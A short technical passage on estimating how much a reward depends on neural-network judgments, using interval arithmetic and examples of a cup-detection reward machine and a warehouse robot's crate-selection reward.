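A tool can estimate these figures by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. The method is quick and never underestimates the change, but can overestimate it. For `judge - judge`, it gives a range from −1 to 1, although the true value is always 0.

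For the reward machine that gives a reward of 1 when a network reports a cup on the table, the entire reward depends on the network. Suppose the warehouse robot gets half its reward for choosing a crate under a weight limit and half for choosing one that doesn't look fragile. All of the reward depends on a network if it checks both conditions, but only half does if an exact condition checks the weight.
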